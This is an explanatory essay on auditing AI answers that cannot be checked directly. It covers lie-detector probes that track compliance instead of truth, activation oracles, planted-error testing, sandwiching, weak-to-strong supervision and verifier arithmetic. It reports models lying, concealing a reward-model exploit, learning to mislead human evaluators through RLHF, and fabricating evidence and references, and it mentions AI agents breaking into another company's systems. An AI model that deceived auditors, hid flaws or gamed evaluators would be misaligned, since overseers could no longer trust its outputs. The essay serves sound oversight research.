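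To test a lie detector, researchers need another way to find out what the model believes, so that they know when it is lying. They therefore can't test the detector on lies that nobody can recognise by other means, and a model that lies very well would produce lies of this kind.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses models that already censor certain subjects instead of models with artificial secrets. Asking the model to classify its own answer was a strong baseline, and probes were a faster alternative that used fewer resources. An auditor should try asking directly, but direct questions never get a confession from some models, such as GPT-3.5, so a denial means little until the auditor knows how often they get one from the model being audited.

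### Probes that follow compliance instead of truth

A probe may detect something that usually accompanies lying, such as breaking an instruction. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this by having Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B play 15 characters who reject basic facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They put about 100 questions to each character and kept only those the model answered correctly as an ordinary assistant.

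They count a character's false statement as a lie if the ordinary assistant would contradict it. An auditor would want a detector to flag such a statement, even though an actor playing a flat-earther arguably isn't lying, because a user who asks about the shape of the Earth gets the same false answer either way.

In the first test, the true answers follow an ordinary system prompt and the false ones follow a character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The second test puts both answers after the character's prompt. Three further tests set truth against something that it usually goes with:

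- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples reward wrong answers, so the model finds the next wrong answer likelier than the right one.
- **A character's belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to express this belief.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", breaks that instruction, and the wrong one, "[11]", follows it.

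The table shows AUROC scores for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A score well below 0.5 means the probe tends to rate false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, stated in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
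| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe, with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Nearly all the older probes failed the compliance test badly. The one exception scored well there only because its verdicts were reversed, and it failed elsewhere. This is worrying for an audit because if a company tells its model to deny a product's fault, a probe that tracks compliance could classify the denial as honest.

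Von Klinski and colleagues built the new probe by adding training examples in which the system prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer. Truth and compliance conflict in these examples, so the probe can't use one as a substitute for the other. Its perfect scores on the last three tests are therefore unsurprising, and its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence that it generalises.

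Other features can probably mislead a probe too. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three special tests, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. The new probe never fell below 0.9 on any of the three models, but all the tests used simple questions with known answers in single-turn conversations.

### How much access an auditor needs

Outside auditors often can't use probes, because developers don't let them see the activations. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved.

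Goyal and colleagues measured the benefit of more access to a model. They trained probes for Mistral Small 3.1 24B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, using the lies from Liars' Bench that models produced under a system prompt instructing them to deceive. They varied how much of the model the probe had access to, the number of training transcripts (100 to 3,000), and the number of weights in the probe (1,200 to 30,000).

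The probes reached an average AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts but no access to the hidden layers. Given the hidden layer nearest the output, they reached 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with all 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, though more on Mistral. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with all 3,000 transcripts. A developer could therefore give an auditor most of the benefit of hidden-layer access by releasing the activations of a single layer.

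These figures hold only for the kind of lie that the probe was trained on. With full access and all the transcripts, the average score fell from 0.99 on that kind of lie to 0.67 on others. In one setting, where pressure to avoid harm led a model to change its usual answer, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47. Training on more transcripts of the original kind often slightly worsened results on other kinds. An auditor who doesn't know why a model might lie should expect a score closer to 0.67 than 0.99, and would do better to collect several kinds of lie than more examples of one.

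The value of access also depends on the purpose of the audit. When the goal was to estimate how differently a small classifier treats two groups of people, the number of queries and the size of the probe mattered more than access. Access mattered most for catching a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a *different* input. A probe given only the final prediction scored about 0.50. Its average score rose by 0.08 with the raw score behind that prediction, by 0.06 with the last hidden layer and by 0.05 with the first. The responses in this part of the study were manipulated, but the models were small, so the exact gains may not carry over to a large language model.

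### Asking questions about activations in words

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (Adam Karvonen, James Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach, which builds on an earlier method called LatentQA. Researchers train the oracle on cases with known answers. For example, they record a model's activations while it reads a prompt, then train the oracle to answer questions about that prompt from the activations alone.

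An oracle might do well on such questions just by reconstructing the text that the model has read. The researchers therefore also tested it on models fine-tuned to contain information that was not in the text, such as a secret word. The oracle had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. On four tasks with earlier methods to compare against, the best oracles at least matched every earlier method that reads a model's internals, and on three they did better than any other method.

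The researchers could check the oracle's answers because they knew the secrets, which nobody does in a real audit. An oracle can also produce a fluent answer when the activations contain nothing relevant. The auditor should therefore ask the oracle the same question about activations from a similar model without the suspected secret. If the oracle describes a secret there too, its first answer is very weak evidence of one.

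The J-space that Gurnee and colleagues reported in July 2026 might allow a more direct approach, because it consists of activity that the model can itself report. Before relying on such a report, an auditor would want to see an intervention like Lindsey's, in which adding a concept to the activations changes what the model reports. Even then, the report would cover only the J-space.

### A sincere answer can be wrong

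Suppose an auditor had a perfect lie detector that flagged every statement the model represented as false and no others. A model trained only on medical books from 1840 would probably represent the claim that bad air causes cholera as true, so the detector would not flag it, even though it is false.

A perfect lie detector helps more when more of the wrong answers are lies. Suppose a model answers 1,000 research questions, giving 50 right answers, 850 honest mistakes and 100 lies. Removing the lies leaves 900 answers and raises the share that are right from 5% to 5.6%. If there were 850 lies and 100 honest mistakes, removing the lies would leave 150 answers, and a third of them would be right.

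The auditor also can't confirm that a real detector still works on questions nobody can answer, because there are no labels to test whether it tracks truth or expert opinion.

A detector is more useful for deciding which of a model's statements to check. If it flags the statement that a shadow on the lung is harmless, the auditor has a good reason to ask for a biopsy. The model may still have misread the scan even if the detector flags nothing.

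## Testing the audit and deciding whether to rely on the answer

An auditor can measure how often an audit fails by running it on questions whose answers a colleague is keeping secret, or on proofs in which the colleague has planted mistakes. Questions that nobody can answer can't be used for this. The auditor needs the false-pass and false-alarm rates from these tests to work out how far to believe an answer that passes.

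### Hidden answers and planted errors

For a test with hidden answers, the colleague collects hard questions that people have only recently answered, preferably after the developer gathered the model's training data. The auditor fixes the whole procedure in advance, including every threshold, and the colleague counts the mistakes. It helps to sort the questions by difficulty, because if the false-pass rate rises from 10% on the easiest third to 30% on the hardest, it is probably even higher on unsolved questions.

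To plant errors, the colleague takes proofs that experts have already verified and changes a sign, drops a case or weakens a condition. After confirming that each change breaks the proof, the colleague mixes the altered proofs with untouched ones to check for false alarms. Suppose the auditor catches all 60 planted errors. If the true miss rate were 5%, the probability of this would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. So at 95% confidence, a perfect score on 60 errors rules out only miss rates above about 5%.

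Planted errors can also help estimate how many natural ones remain. If an auditor finds 45 of 60 planted errors, or three-quarters, and 9 natural ones in the same manuscripts, there are probably about 12 natural errors in total, so about 3 remain. This assumes that natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful. A planted error such as a flipped sign may be conspicuous, whereas a false claim in the draft on the Manin constant got past twelve reviews by strong models.

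Researchers can plant a flaw in a model too. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released such a model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. It exploits biases in the program that scores answers during training, and conceals that it does so. Four human teams had investigated the original version. Because the flaw is known, anyone can use the model to test an auditing method, but success shows only that the method can find this particular flaw.

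### Non-experts who supervise a more capable model

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a more ambitious test, called sandwiching, for tasks on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without help from experts, who grade the results only at the end. The non-experts are in much the same position as an expert questioning a model more capable than any expert, except that someone can tell them afterwards where they went wrong.

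*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first such experiment. Participants answered questions either from the MMLU exam or about a story of about 5,000 words, which they had five minutes to consult. They could chat freely with a model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
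|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People and the model together did better than either alone, but the experiment was easier than a real audit. Participants saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. The researchers also graded the answers with existing answer keys rather than asking experts to grade them. Even so, the participants were overconfident. When their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on the exam and 88% on the stories. Only four people's results counted for each task, because the researchers excluded one participant per group who did very well without the model.

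Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations and found that people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer exam questions correctly. They suggest that part of the gain came from people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy works only as long as people know things the model doesn't.

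They then ran their own experiment with 192 people, who each answered four two-option questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time. Its initial answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions, so anyone who always accepted it would have scored 75%. Participants scored 55% before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. On these figures, they overturned 72 of its 192 wrong answers but failed to accept about 100 of its 576 right ones.

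Half the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both options. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no clear benefit overall. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones. An auditor should therefore compare any procedure that involves human judgement with accepting the model's answer every time.

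Later work uses tasks that have no answer key. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) has non-experts guide a model as it writes a requirements document, and measures how far the result falls short of what expert supervision achieves. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) covers tasks that no single expert can grade, using experts who can only rule answers out. Suppose each case has four possible diagnoses, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. When the model is wrong, the specialist has a one-in-three chance of ruling out its answer. So if specialists rule out the model's answer in 10% of cases, the model is wrong in about 30% of all cases, even though nobody has stated the right diagnosis for any of them.

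### Weak supervisors and strong students

Sandwiching experiments are slow because they need people. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the people with a weak model. They trained the weak model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much stronger model, the student, on those imperfect labels. They also fine-tuned a copy of the strong model on correct labels, to show the best it could do. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

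PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (best − weak supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the best version 90%, the PGR is 0.5.

When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap, whereas a student that only imitated its supervisor would recover none of it. GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to make confident predictions. No method worked consistently across all the tasks. The results were particularly poor for predicting which of two replies people would prefer, which is discouraging because developers use such predictions to train models on human approval.

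The researchers give two reasons why people supervising a superhuman model might do worse. First, such a model could probably imitate human judgements very well, including the mistakes, like the human simulator in the story of the vault, whereas GPT-4 may have been less able to imitate a small model's particular mistakes. Second, GPT-4 had learned from text in which people perform these tasks well, and knowledge that no human has written down might be harder to draw out.

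An auditor without an answer key can't calculate the PGR, since it requires the student's true score. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves that under certain assumptions, the student's gain over its supervisor roughly equals how much the two disagree. An auditor can measure that disagreement, but some of it may come from new mistakes by the student, and it is difficult to check whether the assumptions hold without known answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) studies what happens when new questions differ from the training questions, as they usually do for an auditor.

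### Training that may make evaluators worse

A model's training can also change how well people judge its answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on human approval. They used models with 7 billion weights, and gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a story or ten minutes to judge a program. For the stories, they tried one reward based on people's judgements of similar arguments and another based on general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded models for passing the two simplest tests, which imitates how people check code.

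| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All judgements that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

People approved of the models' answers more often after training, although the answers were barely more accurate. On the stories, the trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

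Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which reports major bugs in the code. After processing, the stories were so short that about 86–88% of the examples they examined lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model had little chance of learning to answer correctly, so it is unsurprising that it learned to persuade. When they fixed the bugs and used a newer model, training appeared to greatly improve accuracy instead of teaching the model to mislead.

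They reran only the stories with the general reward and describe their evidence as "not comprehensive". They also don't dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead. So the figures in the table are poor evidence about ordinary training. The figures may be more informative about questions beyond human knowledge, where a model that can't find the right answer could still earn approval by sounding right.

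In October 2026, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* reported a substantial increase in misaligned behaviour, including fabrication, in models trained only to change people's beliefs. That training rewarded persuasion directly, so the result doesn't show whether training on approval has the same effect. But it is a good reason to test an audit again whenever the developer retrains the model.

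Wen and colleagues' results also suggest that a method that detects planted flaws may not detect others. They tried a kind of probe that had detected bad code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.3%, in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. On their own model's faulty programs, the probe did little better than guessing.

### When the questions have no known answers

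An audit may pass all these tests on questions people can answer and still fail on questions they can't. Nie and colleagues tested *UQ*'s validators on both kinds of question, which is rare. On the exam questions with hidden answers, about 13% of the models' answers were right. The main validator passed 34% of the right answers and about 11% of the wrong ones, so 31% of the answers it passed were right. On the unsolved questions, it passed 144 answers. People could check 91 of these and judged only 10 (11%) to be right. Many of the others cited references that don't exist.

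This fall from 31% to 11% could have happened even if the validator's error rates stayed the same, provided that only about 4% of the answers to the unsolved questions were right. The validator may also have made more mistakes on harder questions. An auditor can't separate these explanations without checking some of the answers the validator rejected, and should spend part of any limited expert time on those.

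### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 20% of candidate proofs are right, and that a verifier passes 95% of the right ones and 42% of the wrong ones. These rates are close to OSVerify's on research-level problems with a weak model. Of 1,000 proofs, 190 right ones and 336 wrong ones pass, so a pass raises the probability that a proof is right from 20% to

190 / (190 + 336) ≈ 36%.

If a second verifier has the same error rates but makes its errors independently of the first, it passes about 181 of those right proofs and 141 of the wrong ones. A proof that passes both then has a 56% chance of being right. If the second verifier makes exactly the same errors as the first, it passes the same 526 proofs, and the chance stays at 36%.

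Real verifiers probably fall somewhere between these extremes. The third column of the table shows a case where half of the wrong proofs that pass the first verifier contain a mistake neither verifier can detect, and the verifiers otherwise err independently.

| Right before any check | After one pass | After two, half of false passes undetectable | After two, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
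| 5% | 11% | 15% | 21% |
| 20% | 36% | 46% | 56% |
| 60% | 77% | 84% | 88% |

If errors were independent, six passes would raise the probability that a proof is right from 20% to about 97%. If half of the first verifier's false passes are undetectable, that probability peaks at about 49% after three passes. Further checks then mostly reject right proofs, because nearly all the remaining wrong ones are undetectable. Something similar may have happened with *UQ*'s main validator. When the researchers increased its rounds of checks from three to five, the share of passed answers that were right fell from 31% to 26%, although the samples were too small to be sure of the difference.

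The auditor can measure how often two verifiers miss the same errors by giving both the same set of planted errors. If each verifier misses 42% of them and their misses are independent, about 18% should be missed by both. If 35% are missed by both, the second verifier adds little.

If a verifier catches all 60 planted errors, its false-pass rate could still be at the 5% limit. At that rate, 83% of the proofs it passes are right if 20% of all the proofs it checks are right, but only about half are if 5% of them are right.

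### Relying on a source that nobody can explain

Philosophers disagree about whether a good record is enough to justify relying on an opaque source. In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued that it can be for computer simulations, a view they call computational reliabilism. Evidence that a simulation usually gives right results can include tests of the software, results that hold up when the assumptions change, a history of successful use and expert judgement.

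The arithmetic only partly supports this view. It requires error rates, not knowledge of how the verifier works. But an answer that the verifier passes is right 77% of the time on questions the model usually gets right and 11% of the time on the hardest ones. For an unsolved problem, someone has to decide which solved problems resemble it, and the verifier's track record can't show which ones do.

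Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that even a high success rate is not enough to make a source trustworthy. He distinguishes *reliable* sources, which are probably right, from *safe* ones, which couldn't easily have been wrong. In one of his examples, a parachute that opens 99% of the time but nearly fails at every jump is reliable, but nobody should trust it. Similarly, someone who believes their lottery ticket has lost because the odds are long is almost certainly right, but doesn't *know* it has lost. They would know if they had read the result in a respected newspaper.

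Pritchard thinks generative AI is like the parachute. The AI usually gives true answers because it has learned to imitate expert ones, but it also invents facts and sources. Changing an image in ways no human can see may completely alter the AI's description of it. He concludes that people can't gain knowledge just by trusting generative AI, but they can by using it together with independent support.

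Safety is hard to include in the risk calculation. A parachute that comes close to failing on every jump and one taken from a batch in which 1% are defective both carry a 1% risk on a single jump, if the jumper can't tell which kind they have. Pritchard points out that parachutists carry a second parachute. If it also opens 99% of the time and fails independently, both will fail only once in 10,000 jumps. If damp in the same cupboard has damaged both, the risk may still be close to 1%. The same reasoning applies to a second verifier. The lottery example also has a simple explanation, since checking the result takes a minute and throwing away a winning ticket could cost millions.

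His distinction is still useful because it suggests what to test. An answer that changes when the question is reworded or a few pixels are altered could easily have been different, and an auditor can check for this without knowing the right answer. But such tests don't support a verdict on generative AI as a whole. A model that names the capital of France correctly in every wording and language seems to be a safe source on that point. The tests can also miss an error that stays the same in every version of the question.

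The two views differ less in practice than they seem to. Under either view, someone can believe the Riemann Hypothesis because of the Lean checks, which provide independent support. The views differ on answers supported only by a good record, where the decision to rely on an answer depends on its intended use.

### Choosing what to do

The threshold for guessing in an exam applies to actions too. If acting on a right answer gains G instead of one point, and acting on a wrong one loses L, it pays on average to act when the probability p that the answer is right satisfies

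p > L / (G + L).

A proof with a 36% chance of being right is well worth a day of a mathematician's time if a correct one would save a month. It is a bad basis for a decision in which the possible loss equals the possible gain, because such a decision requires a probability above 50%. Being able to reverse the decision reduces the possible loss if someone finds the error in time.

The auditor can then proceed as follows.

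1. Write down the action that depends on the answer, what it gains if the answer is right and what it costs if the answer is wrong. Include the cost of discovering the error late.
2. If the answer can come with a certificate at a reasonable price, ask for one, whatever the stakes.
3. Otherwise, estimate the probability that the answer is right from cautious figures. Use a low share of right answers before the check and the upper limit of the false-pass rate. Give a second verifier no credit until tests show that it catches errors the first one misses.
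4. Compare this probability with the threshold, and use the table to choose a response.

| Loss if the answer is wrong | The decision can be reversed in time | The decision can't be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Rely on the answer | Rely on it in part |
| Large | Rely on it in part | Seek a certificate, or withhold judgement |

Relying on an answer in part means taking only steps whose consequences would be tolerable if the answer were wrong. A campaign that receives a surprising election forecast could move a tenth of its budget and wait for the next polls. A doctor whose model classifies a shadow on the lung as harmless could arrange another scan instead of operating or ending follow-up. The second scan would also give the auditor a result to compare with the model's reading.

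Suppose a hospital wants to encrypt its records with a method whose security rests on a machine-written proof. This decision belongs in the bottom right of the table because nobody can take back leaked records. If a leak would cost 99 times what the new method saves, the hospital needs a probability above 99% that the proof is right. If 20% of such proofs are right and the verifier passes 95% of the right ones, its false-pass rate has to be below about 0.24%. Showing this would take about 1,250 planted errors caught in a row, and the auditor would still have to assume that the real errors are no harder to find. A formal proof that the method meets a precise definition of security would be much stronger evidence, though the hospital would still need to check that the definition fits its own system.

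If no certificate is available, the hospital should withhold judgement and keep its present encryption method, as it would have done without the model's answer. This has its own risks. If the present encryption is already failing, keeping it could be the more dangerous choice, so the hospital should compare the risk of keeping it with the risk of relying on the answer.
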